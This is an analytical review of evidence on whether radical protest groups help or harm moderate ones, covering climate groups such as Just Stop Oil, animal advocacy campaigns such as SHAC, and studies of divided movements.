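The question about climate activism is the closest to a flank effect, but Berglund and colleagues did not study it directly. They have stronger evidence on how the public came to know Just Stop Oil and what people learned about the group.

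From March 2022 to March 2025, British newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil considerably more than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion, an older protest group that had moved away from disruption. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a London march at least a hundred times as large as any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil's small disruptive actions got more coverage that month. If editors have limited space for climate protest, Just Stop Oil may have taken publicity from the peaceful marchers, but the coverage counts cannot show whether newspapers would otherwise have covered the march more.

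Much of the attention was hostile. In the database that Berglund and colleagues searched, articles about the group were most often filed under civil unrest, followed by crime. "Tennis" came up almost as often as "climate change". The Daily Mail, which gave the group more coverage than any other paper, used the term "eco-zealots" in 792 of 2,506 articles. It was much kinder to people who sawed down the cameras that enforce a London pollution charge, calling them activists or vigilantes. Lawbreaking therefore probably doesn't fully explain the paper's hostility to Just Stop Oil, and milder tactics might not have earned the group much better treatment in the Mail.

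Journalists gave the activists less space to explain themselves over time. In a sample of 60 articles, the share that quoted them roughly halved between April 2022 and June 2023. Even the left-leaning Guardian, which was fairly balanced, stated the group's demand clearly in 19 of 27 articles in April 2022 but only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

This may help explain why so few people understood the demand. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83 per cent had heard of Just Stop Oil, but only 7 per cent could say with reasonable accuracy that it opposed new fossil fuel production rather than all use of fossil fuels. The sample was not nationally representative, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. A separate YouGov survey found that 16 per cent of the public viewed the group favourably. The figure was 33 per cent among Labour voters and 4 per cent among Conservative voters.

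Public opinion briefly turned against Just Stop Oil's demand. In May 2023 more people supported than opposed a ban on new oil and gas licences in the North Sea. By June the two sides were level, and by July opponents were ahead. Conservative voters accounted for most of the change. Over the same months Conservative ministers defended new licences as a way to reduce dependence on imported energy. The Labour Party opposed new licences, and the energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called it the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". By February 2025 supporters of a ban were ahead again, by about as much as in May 2023.

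Berglund and colleagues attribute the swing to the government's arguments rather than the protests. They reason that few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted and that the voters who moved were those most likely to listen to Conservative ministers. But Conservatives also disliked Just Stop Oil the most, so one would expect them to reject a policy once a minister had tied it to the group. They didn't need to know the group's exact demand, because Shapps had made the connection for them. The polls cannot separate the effect of that connection from that of the argument about imports.

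The remark about Labour was an opponent's attempt at assimilation. It did not keep Labour out of office, though voters choose governments for many reasons. The Labour government kept its ban on new licences, and in March 2025 Just Stop Oil announced an end to its disruptive protests, saying it had won. Labour already had the ban as a policy when Shapps attacked it, and Berglund and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the parties would have taken different positions without Just Stop Oil.

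The better argument for Just Stop Oil's influence is that it helped make oil and gas licences a political issue. Newspaper articles mentioning these licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after coverage of the group had risen. Yet the government was defending new licences that summer, which would have produced many such articles anyway. In the months when Just Stop Oil received the most coverage, coverage of licences did not rise with it, because reporting focused on the protesters themselves.

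The clearest harm was to the right to protest. Conservative ministers cited Just Stop Oil to justify new anti-protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its members to four or five years in prison. In February 2022, before the group became known, 63 per cent of the public already backed proposals to criminalise tactics such as blocking roads. But in a 2023 poll that did not mention the group, only 29 per cent favoured prison for disruptive but nonviolent protest. A year later, a majority approved of the long sentences for the group's members. The polls used different questions, but the gap suggests that the group's reputation made harsh punishment easier to defend.

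Moderates are subject to the same laws, so this could be a negative radical flank effect. The effect seems limited so far because, according to police statistics, officers used the new powers mainly against Just Stop Oil. Berglund and colleagues also object to blaming activists for a government's decision to repress them. That is fair, but a moderate group planning a march still has to consider whether a radical group makes restrictions more likely, whoever is responsible for them.

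Davis and Finnerty have belonged to other civil disobedience groups, though not to Just Stop Oil, so the favourable verdicts may warrant some caution. But most of the evidence comes from public polls and newspaper counts that others can check.

### Last Generation and Fridays for Future

In Germany the moderate group, Fridays for Future, was itself a protest movement, which gave journalists more reason to compare it with Last Generation. The research on German news described earlier found that most papers treated only Last Generation as extreme or criminal, though right-leaning papers made this distinction less clearly. According to the University of Hamburg summary of the 2025 study, conservative and right-leaning outlets, including the national newspapers FAZ and Bild, used the angriest language, even in reports on Fridays for Future. In a companion study of the social network X, the same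 team found that Last Generation's road blockades provoked stronger reactions and more polarisation than the school strikes, and that the users who spread insults were mostly right-wing.

The difference in coverage shows that the two groups could be contrasted, but not that Last Generation improved the coverage of Fridays for Future, which might have been just as good without Last Generation. In *Mediatized Radical Flank Effects*, Hunger, Saldivia Gonzatti and Siebler design a more direct test. They combine a record of protests by radical groups from 2019 to 2024 with reports in five national outlets to see whether Fridays for Future becomes more visible or gets worse coverage after radicals act. Because they follow the same movement over time, they don't have to assume that the two groups would otherwise have received similar coverage.

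The cause may have benefited even though Last Generation was unpopular. Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, found that Germans became more worried about climate change after both kinds of protest. A worried person could still refuse to join either group.

Sprengholz and Meier (2024), in *Radical Climate Movements*, found that drawing attention to strict government responses did not increase support for Last Generation among 1,132 people in Germany. People who thought the government's response was both strict and inappropriate did donate more, but few held that view. This limits the argument that repression backfires, because people have to feel that the authorities have wronged the activists, and many Germans already resented the group. Last Generation later renamed itself New Generation, which the Hamburg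 researchers describe as a way to escape its established image and return attention to the climate.

### Fossil fuel divestment

In the United States, a campaign with radical demands but fairly conventional tactics may have changed how the press discussed climate policy. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" and, with his organisation 350.org, urged universities to sell their shares in it. Earlier campaigners had mostly wanted limits on carbon across the economy and avoided treating one industry as an enemy. Students petitioned and pressed their universities, and 749 institutions had joined by September 2017, according to Roberts (2017) in *The McKibben effect*. The campaign hardly affected the share prices of the large fossil fuel companies.

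Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman looked for an indirect effect in about 42,000 news articles on climate change from 2011 to 2015. They describe the results in The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, and a journal published the full study in 2019. They first measured how often McKibben, 350.org and divestment appeared, then traced how the idea of divestment spread into articles that did not depend on its original advocates. Finally, they mapped the debate as a network of topics and measured how central each topic was. A topic is central if it is connected to other central topics, so its score reflects its position in the debate, not how many people agree with it.

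Until the middle of 2012, liberal and conservative topics were about equally central, and radical ones were on the edge. In late 2012 and 2013, divestment and liberal proposals such as a carbon tax moved towards the centre. Apart from a slump from late 2014 to mid-2015, both stayed more central than before. The conservative position, which mostly denied the problem, became less central. Business publications also began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning oil, gas and coal reserves that would lose their value if governments limited emissions. A moral attack on an industry had become a warning to investors, which even the governor of the Bank of England repeated.

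Schifeling and Hoffman call this a positive radical flank effect, but they measured the prominence of moderate ideas, not gains for moderate groups. The timing is also only suggestive, because President Obama announced a new climate plan in 2013, which would have brought climate policy into the news without McKibben's help. The financial argument was also older than the campaign. McKibben drew on *Unburnable Carbon*, a 2011 report by a group of financial analysts called Carbon Tracker, and he may have made its argument famous.

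Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, had a far smaller effect on the debate than the divestment campaign. Schifeling and Hoffman suggest that others can translate a radical idea into their own terms only if it is close enough to mainstream views. Investors could restate divestment as a matter of financial risk, but they had no comparable use for an attack on capitalism. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on a single comparison, and a book is a much smaller effort than a campaign on hundreds of campuses. Roberts adds that the American debate was unusual, because one of the two main parties rejected climate policy altogether, and that the data end before Donald Trump's election in 2016.

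If the campaign did help, its demands mattered more than its methods. In the experiments, by contrast, radical aims did little to help a moderate group. The two findings are compatible because the experimenters asked people whether they liked an organisation, while Schifeling and Hoffman traced which policies journalists discussed.

### Staples and its choice of partner

Companies sometimes respond to radicals by working with moderates. The Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational American environmental group, protested against the office supplies chain Staples and called for a boycott because Staples bought from companies that were destroying forests in Indonesia. Staples responded by cooperating with the Environmental Defense Fund, which prefers to work with business. According to Grandy and Hiatt, the company saw the moderate group as an acceptable negotiating partner.

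Staples, which sells large amounts of paper, had reason to take the threat seriously. The same activists had just campaigned against the home improvement chain Home Depot, where one of them dressed as a bear and chained himself to the rafters. *Bringing the Battle to the Suburbs*, a hostile account from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Home Depot gave in and removed the disputed wood, and that protests at Staples stores followed.

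This is crisis bargaining, and it fits Baron and colleagues' model. But one case cannot show how much the Environmental Defense Fund gained, because it might have reached an agreement with Staples anyway. The Home Depot case also shows that a company may give the radicals what they want, which gives moderates no new role.

Grandy and Hiatt cite a broader, earlier study of American oil and gas companies, which Hiatt led. It found that when climate activists protested and Congress also held hearings, companies became less likely to concede to the radicals and more likely to respond to the moderates. Officials can find radicals useful in the same way. According to The Conversation, Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked the combative campaigner David Brower because "he makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable".

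### American hydropower licences

The same combination of radical and moderate tactics can have opposite effects depending on how much freedom officials have. Grandy and Hiatt examined 778 applications to run US hydroelectric plants between 1987 and 2019. A federal commission issues the licences, but states can add conditions or delay approval by refusing to certify that a project meets their water standards. California and New York use this power freely, while Kansas and Indiana follow only the federal rules.

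River and wildlife groups opposed many of the projects because dams and turbines can kill fish and damage riverbanks. The researchers classed protests reported in newspapers as radical tactics and formal objections to an application as moderate ones. The protests were a mild form of radicalism, closer to an ordinary demonstration than to the M25 blockade. About 12 per cent of applications faced both tactics together at some point.

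To measure officials' discretion, meaning their freedom to interpret and apply the law, Grandy and Hiatt used an index of 20 kinds of state law that protect property owners from regulation. More of these laws meant less discretion. They then estimated how long each application took to win approval with the model

log(*t*) = *bF* + controls + error

where *t* is the time to approval and *F* is 1 if an application faced both protests and formal objections, and 0 if not. The controls include each tactic on its own, so *b* reflects what happens when they occur together. Both tactics together multiply the waiting time by *e* to the power *b*. In states with high discretion *b* was 0.641, which means a wait 1.9 times as long. The ranges in the table are rough calculations from the published margins of error.

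| Officials' discretion | Change in waiting time when protests and objections coincided | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| All states | 33% longer | 23% shorter to 130% longer |
| High | 90% longer | 25% to 189% longer |
| Low | 33% shorter | 4% to 53% shorter |

The average wait was 1,695 days, so the delay in high-discretion states came to about four years. In low-discretion states, projects won approval about a year and a half sooner. A researcher who looked only at the country as a whole would have found no clear effect.

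Grandy and Hiatt attribute the difference to who takes the blame. Officials with a lot of discretion are answerable for their decisions, so protests can damage their reputation, and they can end the trouble by giving the moderates some of what they want. Officials with little discretion can say that they are only following the law and direct complaints to the legislators who wrote it, who can dismiss the whole movement as extremist. In states where officials had little discretion, formal objections were associated with longer waits when the researchers analyzed them separately, because the rules required officials to consider them. Protests seem to have made those objections less effective.

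The first half of this explanation has better support than the second. If the share of applications facing both tactics was similar everywhere, the result for low-discretion states rests on only about 22 of 187 applications. Grandy and Hiatt also inferred the legislators' role from licensing times and did not observe them dismissing anyone. However, the obvious bias in the data would not produce this result. A slow review gives protesters more time to organise, which would make protests appear to cause delays, but the projects they opposed moved faster. The pattern also held when the researchers measured discretion by the number of state agencies involved in licensing.

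Delay is a limited victory, since 88 per cent of the applications had won approval by the end of the study. A river group might care more about whether a dam has a fish passage than about when it opens, but the researchers did not measure the conditions attached to licences. In an exploratory analysis, they found that companies faced less obstruction if they dealt with the concerns of regulators and moderate groups early. For a moderate group, these early talks may be the best time to ask for a fish passage, while the company still has reason to fear a protest.

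## Animal advocacy: company campaigns, disruption and repression

Animal groups have also combined private talks with the threat of protest in campaigns targeting hundreds of companies. Some campaigns stayed within the law and others included arson, so they offer very different evidence on whether radicals help moderates.

Reform groups seek better treatment of farmed animals, such as more space or an end to cages. Abolitionists want people to stop using animals altogether, and usually promote veganism. Groups with more radical aims do not necessarily use more disruptive tactics. A reform group might picket a restaurant chain for months, while an abolitionist group might only hand out recipes.

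### Cage-free pledges

A cage-free pledge is a company's promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. Advocates usually ask for one privately. If the company refuses, they may criticise it online, contact its executives and protest outside its branches until it agrees. Adleberg notes in *Protests Intervention Report* (2018) that The Humane League and Mercy For Animals have run targeted protests against companies. Other groups, such as Compassion in World Farming, mostly advise companies and praise those that improve. In principle, a company under pressure from one group could make a deal with another, as Staples did over paper.

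In 2025 the Open Wing Alliance, an international coalition that The Humane League founded, reported that companies had met about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges whose deadlines had passed. Progress looks slower when measured in hens. Roughly two-fifths of American laying hens lived outside cages in early 2025, up from about a tenth in the mid-2010s. Many large American food companies had set 2025 deadlines, and meeting them all would have required well over half the national flock to be cage-free. The figures differ partly because a small hotel chain counts as much as a supermarket in the pledge total, which also excludes promises not yet due.

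None of this is strong evidence of a flank effect. Often the same organisation makes the polite request, runs the protest and negotiates the agreement, so there is no separate moderate group for the radicals to help. Companies also had other reasons to switch to cage-free eggs. In 2018 California voters approved a ban on selling eggs from caged hens, and a company with shops there would have needed new suppliers even if nobody had protested.

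A better test would check whether groups that only negotiate win more pledges from companies whose competitors have just faced a protest than from similar companies in a quieter period, as they should if pressure groups help them. Research on animal protest is still far from providing such a test. Adleberg found so little research on the subject that Adleberg's report had to rely on studies of other movements.

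### The 2023 Grand National

On 15 April 2023, members of the British animal rights group Animal Rising got onto the course at the Grand National, the country's biggest horse race, and delayed the start. They wanted to draw attention to factory farming and other uses of animals.

Social Change Lab surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,997 people before the race and 1,720 afterwards, according to Faunalytics' *Effects Of A Disruptive Animal Rights Protest*. As with the M25 blockade, the researchers checked whether people who became more aware of the protest, or of the group behind it, also changed their views.

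Rogers, Özden and colleagues report that the protest drew attention. People who had heard more about it were more likely to say they had thought about animal welfare or rights in the past week. More than 400 articles mentioned Animal Rising in a single day. Sign-ups to join its actions rose when a journalist leaked the plan, and again just before the race. Donations after the protest reached their highest level of the year so far, apart from one unusual day in February.

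Public opinion moved in the other direction. The more people had heard about the protest or Animal Rising, the less they agreed that society has a broken relationship with animals or needs to change how it treats animals used for entertainment and food. They also thought less of vegans. People who had heard more about the protest became more likely to say that using animals for entertainment is morally acceptable, but those who had heard more about Animal Rising did not.

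The losses came only from people who already held fairly unfavourable views about animals. The protest had a positive effect among people with very favourable views, but there were far fewer of them. Compared with people who heard about the protest on the BBC, support for Animal Rising was lower among those who heard about it on the television channel ITV and higher among those who learned of it from the Guardian, social media or friends. Rogers and colleagues adjusted for politics and attitudes to animals, but people choose their newspapers and friends, so some of this difference may have existed before the race.

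Social Change Lab's *Short and long-term effects of disruptive animal rights protest* found that six months later, people who had heard about the protest no longer held worse attitudes. A new nationally representative sample was also more favourable to animals overall than the sample from before the race. Social Change Lab suggests that anger at the protesters faded while their message remained, but it warns that other events could explain the improvement.

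The evidence that the backlash faded is stronger than the evidence that the message lasted. If the message had lasted because of the protest, people who had heard a lot about the protest should have become more favourable than people who had heard little, and they had not. The protest could still have affected the whole country by starting conversations that reached everyone, but a survey without a control group cannot detect such an effect. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of the wider research, finds too little evidence to conclude that protests reliably improve public opinion in the long term.

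A later experiment adds evidence of the short-term harm. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* found that disruptive protests may worsen attitudes to animals and make people less willing to act on their behalf. The organisation cautions that the damage might not last outside an experiment.

The surveys offer only indirect evidence of a flank effect. Unlike the M25 study, which tracked support for Friends of the Earth, they did not track support for a moderate animal charity, and the recorded donations and sign-ups went to the radicals. The colder view of vegans is the result closest to assimilation, since most vegans had nothing to do with the race. A charity might have found it harder to recruit vegans that April, but the difficulty probably did not last the year.

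### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

Activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in Britain in 1999 to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for experiments on animals. They pressured the laboratory and its shareholders, customers and suppliers. Over 250 companies cut ties with the laboratory, according to Ellefsen and Busher (2020), who interviewed 20 organisers and observed two criminal trials for *The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign*.

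The campaign had an open wing, which organised demonstrations and published the names of targets, and an underground wing, which damaged property and made threats.

| Period | What activists did | What happened to the laboratory and the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2001 | Demonstrations, protest camps outside directors' homes, some sabotage; in 2001 an attacker hit the chief executive with a pick-axe handle | The laboratory came within hours of bankruptcy before the government and the Bank of England rescued it |
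| 2002–2007 | Protests spread abroad; more threats and property damage, and some incendiary devices | Police and prosecutors gained new powers, and in May 2007 about 700 officers raided 32 addresses in three countries |
| 2008–2014 | Fewer protests in Britain; attacks on the European mainland | Courts imposed heavy sentences, and SHAC closed in 2014 |

Fear seems to have driven many of the companies away. Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'* summarises a study based on interviews with activists and the laboratory's executives. Companies often gave ethical reasons for leaving, but the executives said most had feared becoming targets. Organisers of the open wing agreed that the radicals made the movement look much more dangerous than it was. One activist told Ellefsen and Busher that ten people had protested at a London champagne reception, and one of them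 had kicked over a table. The activist remembered reading in the next day's Financial Times that the guests were terrified, and said the company then dropped the laboratory.

This resembles crisis bargaining, except that companies gave the radicals what they wanted instead of turning to a moderate group. Intimidation seems to be the reason, since it is unlikely that so many suppliers would have developed ethical objections to the laboratory's work just as activists began visiting their directors at home. However, the laboratory's executives had a motive to blame intimidation, because the alternative was that their partners found its work unethical.

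The campaign's focus may have helped too. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* suggests that SHAC was more successful than many animal protests because it tried to harm one company's business, rather than to end all animal experiments or persuade people to become vegan. A supplier could end its part in the dispute by cancelling one contract, whereas people who give up meat have to keep avoiding it.

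### Who bore the repression?

The 2007 arrests removed SHAC's founders, who had led its open wing. Prosecutors charged 15 people with conspiracy to blackmail, which carried a maximum sentence of 14 years. Lawful and unlawful protests by militant animal groups in Britain declined steadily between 2006 and 2010, according to police figures that Ellefsen and Busher cite. In the study that Faunalytics summarises, the authorities mostly pursued organisers who worked openly and refused to condemn the saboteurs, partly because secret cells were harder to find. Falling public approval of SHAC made this easier for the government.

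This is limited evidence that repression spreads from radicals to moderates, because the open wing was moderate only compared with people who set cars on fire. Its members held intimidating protests outside private homes, and many openly supported the underground groups. The trials also showed that some people in the main organisation had taken part in both open and underground action. The evidence therefore shows that legal pressure reached lawful protesters within a radical campaign, but not that police targeted animal charities outside it.

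Those charities may have suffered in other ways. In 2004 a separate underground group stole the remains of a relative of guinea pig farmers and refused to return them until the farm stopped breeding animals for experiments. The farmers gave in, but Ellefsen and Busher report that public anger spread to SHAC and the wider animal liberation movement. Towards the end, the nonviolent movement also criticised SHAC heavily. Yet a newer generation of activists was gaining influence by promoting veganism and opposing livestock farming, so the crackdown evidently left room for other kinds of animal advocacy.

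A former organiser recalled that underground actions became more frequent and more serious as the authorities restricted open protest. Some activists reasoned that if they could be arrested for shouting outside a laboratory, they might as well do something more militant. In a separate article on SHAC, Ellefsen identifies four forms of legal repression: protest controls initiated by elites, laws aimed at the campaign, the removal of its leaders, and restrictions that kept activists out of action for longer. Removing leaders is risky for a government if they also restrain the underground. In Britain, however, the feared escalation did not follow. Ellefsen and Busher attribute this partly to fear and exhaustion, but also to activists' belief that they now needed public support.

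### The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act

The U.S. Congress responded to similar campaigns with the *Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act* (2006). The Act makes it a crime to intentionally damage property, or put someone in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, in order to damage or interfere with a business or institution that uses animals. Conspiring or attempting to do so is also a crime. The law also protects people and companies that deal with an animal business, which were SHAC's usual targets. The maximum sentence rises from one year, when nobody is hurt or frightened and losses are small, to 20 years when losses exceed $1 million, and to life if someone dies.

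As written, the law exempts peaceful picketing and other protected speech, and its definition of economic damage excludes losses from a lawful boycott that follows the release of information about a business. It should therefore not apply to a moderate group that publishes footage from a farm and persuades shoppers to buy elsewhere.

McCoy, in *Subverting Justice*, argues that the law is so vague, and the label "terrorist" so damaging, that lawful advocates may keep quiet anyway. This is plausible because a small charity may not want to pay a lawyer to find out whether a protest is exempt. But self-censorship is hard to measure because it leaves few records, and researchers would need to know which lawful campaigns groups dropped and why. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, examined whether three federal sentencing laws reduced attacks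 by radicals, rather than whether lawful advocates censored themselves.

In *The Radical Debate*, the sociologist Carol Glasser (2014) criticises both sides of the argument over illegal activism for relying on anecdotes and defining their terms differently. She tests their claims using records of illegal animal activism in the United States from 1990 to 2010 and press coverage of a sample of these actions. In *Waves of Contention*, Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015) compare the American animal rights, civil rights and AIDS movements. They find that when state repression was significant, radicals did not help the rest of a movement before or at the peak of protest. Radicals' lack of formal organisation also appeared to provoke repression.

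SHAC's history partly fits this. SHAC came closest to closing the laboratory before the harshest repression began, and some companies resumed business with the laboratory as the state weakened the campaign. But three American movements are too few to establish a general rule. Governments also tend to repress the movements that threaten them most, so it is hard to separate the effect of repression from the effect of whatever provoked it.

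### Do reforms make animal use more acceptable?

Abolitionists worry that even successful reforms can do harm. If an animal group praises a supermarket for selling cage-free eggs, shoppers may conclude that eating eggs is fine. Wrenn, in *Why Can't We All Just Get Along*, argues that abolitionists give the movement the ideal of a vegan society, and that they fear the movement will lose this ideal if it concentrates on better farms.

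Reformers reply that hens alive today benefit from leaving their cages, whatever happens to veganism later. They also argue that higher welfare standards make animal products more expensive, and that reform campaigns attract supporters who may later want further change. Wrenn notes that moderates often defend the large welfare organisations as necessary for recruitment.

The effect on consumption depends on whether higher prices discourage people more than reassurance encourages them. As an invented example, suppose that cage-free rules raise the price of eggs by 15 per cent, and that people buy 0.2 per cent fewer eggs for each 1 per cent rise in price. Sales would then fall by 3 per cent. But if shoppers felt so much better about eggs that they bought over 3.1 per cent more at any given price, the reform would increase consumption. A fairly small change in attitudes could therefore determine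 whether consumption rises or falls. Measuring the actual effect would require tracking what people buy before and after a reform, and comparing them with similar shoppers elsewhere.

Research on flank effects mostly examines how radicals affect moderates, so it offers little evidence on the abolitionists' complaint that moderates harm the radicals' cause. Faunalytics' *The Rhetorical Dimensions Of Radical Flank Effects* summarises a study of whether moderate groups adopt more progressive language as radical groups campaign alongside them, and how this affects the moderates' resources. The study covers only one moderate and one radical group in each of the animal and environmental movements, and does not try to establish causation. The animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues gives reformers little reason to expect help from abolitionist demands alone.

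Better data would not settle the whole dispute. If consumption rose by 1 per cent after a reform, but every hen had room to walk and spread its wings, many reformers would call that a success. An abolitionist who objects to keeping hens at all would object that more animals were being used.

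## Do divided movements win less?

Activists in most movements worry that internal disputes waste time, as when animal advocates argue with each other about cage-free eggs instead of campaigning against farms and supermarkets. William Gamson concluded from his study of 53 American protest groups that this worry was justified. But later researchers found that the civil rights movement protested more when its organisations had more varied goals, and that governments concede more often to divided separatists than to united ones. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "division" can mean at least four things and each study measured only one or two of them.

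### Four kinds of division

- Variety in goals or tactics. One group sues a city over its schools while another marches through it.
- Competition for members, money and attention. Two charities send appeals to the same households.
- Open dispute over how to describe the problem. Activists argue about what is wrong, what would fix it, or how to present it to outsiders.
- Schism. Part of an organisation leaves and forms a rival one.

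A movement can have any one of these without the others. If the two charities have the same aims and write the same letters, they compete without adding variety. If one began testing river water and recruited anglers to help, the movement would become more varied and the competition would probably ease.

Ghaziani and Kretschmer (2019) argue in *Infighting and Insurrection* that infighting does not always lead to schisms or defections. In 1981, American peace groups formed the June 12 Coalition to organise demonstrations around a United Nations meeting on the arms race. Its leaders fought over whether to demand only a freeze on nuclear weapons or to connect the weapons to wider injustices, and each side wanted credit for leading the movement. The demonstrations still went ahead and, Kretschmer reports, drew huge crowds and much public attention.

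A schism can leave a movement with two working organisations. When the National Organization for Women decided to support abortion rights, a group of conservative members from Ohio walked out of its conference. They later formed the Women's Equity Action League, which took in women who were uncomfortable with such polarising issues. Both organisations kept campaigning for women's rights, and some of the League's members might otherwise have left the movement.

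### Gamson's 53 protest groups

The best-known evidence that division hurts concerns schism and comes from Gamson, who selected groups at random from hundreds of candidates. He judged each group by whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for its supporters and whether those supporters gained new advantages (Giugni 1994, *The outcomes of social movements*). A group could win advantages without being accepted, which Gamson called preemption, or be accepted without winning any, which he called co-optation.

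*What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49 per cent of the groups won most or all of the advantages they wanted. Groups that had split were less likely to do so. A likely reason, which Fuller takes from a later analysis, is that rival factions compete for resources and end up fighting each other more than their opponents.

Gamson also found that centralised, hierarchical groups were more likely to succeed and better at avoiding schisms. Central leadership alone might have produced the victories, in which case the groups that split would have done worse even if the splits did no harm. Gamson mostly compared groups on one trait at a time, so he could not rule this out. But he published his full data, and other researchers reanalysed it with methods that consider several traits together.

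Most reanalyses of Gamson's data supported his finding that divided groups did worse. According to Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998), Steedly and Foley ranked the traits that went with success in this order: not trying to replace the opponent, having many alliances, avoiding factionalism, having specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions. In 1992 Frey and colleagues repeated the analysis on Gamson's original data and on two corrected versions, and also found that groups did better if they avoided factionalism and did not try to replace their opponents.

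Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, found that groups with many strong allies tended to do better than groups that fought alone. This suggests that having many separate organisations does not in itself harm a movement. A movement of ten organisations that help each other would look fragmented, but each would have the advantage of allies.

The sociologist Jack Goldstone disagreed with nearly all of this. In a 1980 reanalysis, he found that neither organisation nor tactics affected whether groups succeeded, and that the timing of their victories depended on national crises instead. If Goldstone was right, a split makes little difference, and a group that stays united may still win nothing in a decade without a national crisis. He, Gamson and several other scholars went on to argue about methods.

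Everyone in this debate used the same 53 groups, so the agreement among the reanalyses is weaker evidence than agreement among four or five separate studies would be. The sample is also small, so only a large effect would have stood out. Even if half of the groups had split, a difference in success rates of less than about 27 percentage points could easily have been due to chance.

Another critic, Morris Zelditch, pointed out that the cases were not independent, since one group's success may depend on what happens to another. This matters especially for schism, because if a breakaway group wins a new law, the organisation it left may look like a failure even though the movement has gained. Gamson's finding is about how individual organisations fared, so it offers little evidence on whether a movement with many organisations achieves less than a movement with few.

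### Disputes and competition

Open disputes have a worse record in peace movements than the June 12 demonstrations suggest. In 1993 the sociologist Robert Benford published a study of disputes among nuclear disarmament activists over how to describe the nuclear threat. According to Kretschmer's summary, factionalism was inevitable once groups' accounts of the issue ranged from moderate to radical. Groups at the extremes had the most trouble, both internally and with other groups, and fell apart when they could not resolve it.

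The campaign for a nuclear freeze suffered in a similar way. Its moderates lobbied politely for gradual cuts in weapons spending, because they wanted to keep elected officials on their side. Its grassroots radicals wanted to change all of American defence policy, and some broke into secure areas, hit weapons with hammers and poured their own blood on them. As the two wings struggled for control, progress stalled and they came to distrust each other.

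It is hard to tell how much of this the disputes caused. The radicals and moderates differed in tactics and aims as well as in how they described the problem, so these cases involved both variety and open conflict. The freeze campaign also depended on Congress and the president, who might have refused even a united movement. The cases do show that a dispute can use up an organisation's time, and that groups with uncompromising beliefs may find it especially hard to end one.

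A large coalition can reduce the harm from its divisions by making fewer demands. Patrick Lacefield, who was active in several of the June 12 Coalition's member groups, thought the coalition could include people with many different views on Cuba, abortion or the military budget, but could not campaign effectively on all of those issues at once. His solution would narrow the coalition's demands without making the movement less varied.

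Research on competition has mostly examined whether organisations survive rather than whether they win. Sarah Soule and Brayden King (2008) found that competition led protest organisations in the American peace, women's and environmental movements to specialise in a narrower range of goals and tactics. Specialised organisations were less likely to survive, unless a few large organisations dominated the field. A small group may do well by serving people whom the large organisations neglect, but its position is weaker when dozens of other small groups do the same.

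An organisation can close without hurting its cause. A campaign against a single dam has no reason to continue after the government cancels the dam, and a weak group's members may do more good in a stronger one. Soule and King's results therefore give the director of a small organisation much more reason to worry about competition than they give a supporter of the cause.

### Variety in the civil rights movement

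The most detailed evidence that division can help comes from Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*. They followed 292 national Black organisations from 1955 to 1988, using a directory compiled by asking each one about its main goals and activities. The data covered 23 kinds of goal, from radical social change to promoting friendship within the group, and 51 kinds of activity, which Olzak and Ryo called tactics. These included lobbying, lawsuits, boycotts and marches, but also job training, health care and arts festivals.

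For each year, Olzak and Ryo measured how varied the organisations were with the Simpson index,

*S* = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

where each *p* is the share of organisations with a particular goal, and *n* is the number of different goals. They calculated a separate index for tactics. The result is the probability that two organisations picked at random have different goals. If ten organisations all have the same goal, *S* is 0. If nine want one thing and one wants another, it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18, and if they divide five and five, it is 0.5. An even spread over all 23 goals would give about 0.96.

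They compared the indices with two outcomes in the following year: the number of nonviolent civil rights protests that the New York Times reported, and the budget of the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which investigates complaints and assesses government policy. They treated this budget as a sign of how far the movement was getting the policies it wanted.

| | Protests in the next year | Commission's budget in the next year |
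|---|---|---|
| More varied goals | More | No clear difference |
| More varied tactics | No clear difference | Larger |

By a rough calculation from the published figures, a rise of 0.01 in the index for goals was associated with about twice as many protests a year later. If the statistical model is right, chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one between tactics and the budget less than once in a thousand times.

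Olzak and Ryo attribute the difference to who has to act. People have to turn up for a protest, and new goals give new kinds of people a reason to join. Budgets depend on officials, who are more likely to notice what organisations do than what their founding documents say. This fits the movement's history. Fuller doubts that the NAACP, SNCC or CORE could have achieved alone what they did together.

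But Olzak and Ryo report that the movement's activities diversified as they became more moderate, with more lobbying and advocacy alongside protest, so more varied tactics were not necessarily more radical. A new health clinic could also raise the index. The result may therefore show that a movement known for protest gained from lobbying more, but it does not show that adding a disruptive group to a movement of lobbyists would increase the budget.

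The budget is also an odd measure of victory. The Commission could study segregated schools but could not integrate them, and Congress might give it more money instead of passing stronger laws. The full model of the budget uses 11 explanatory factors to account for only 32 yearly figures, so a different choice of factors could change the answer.

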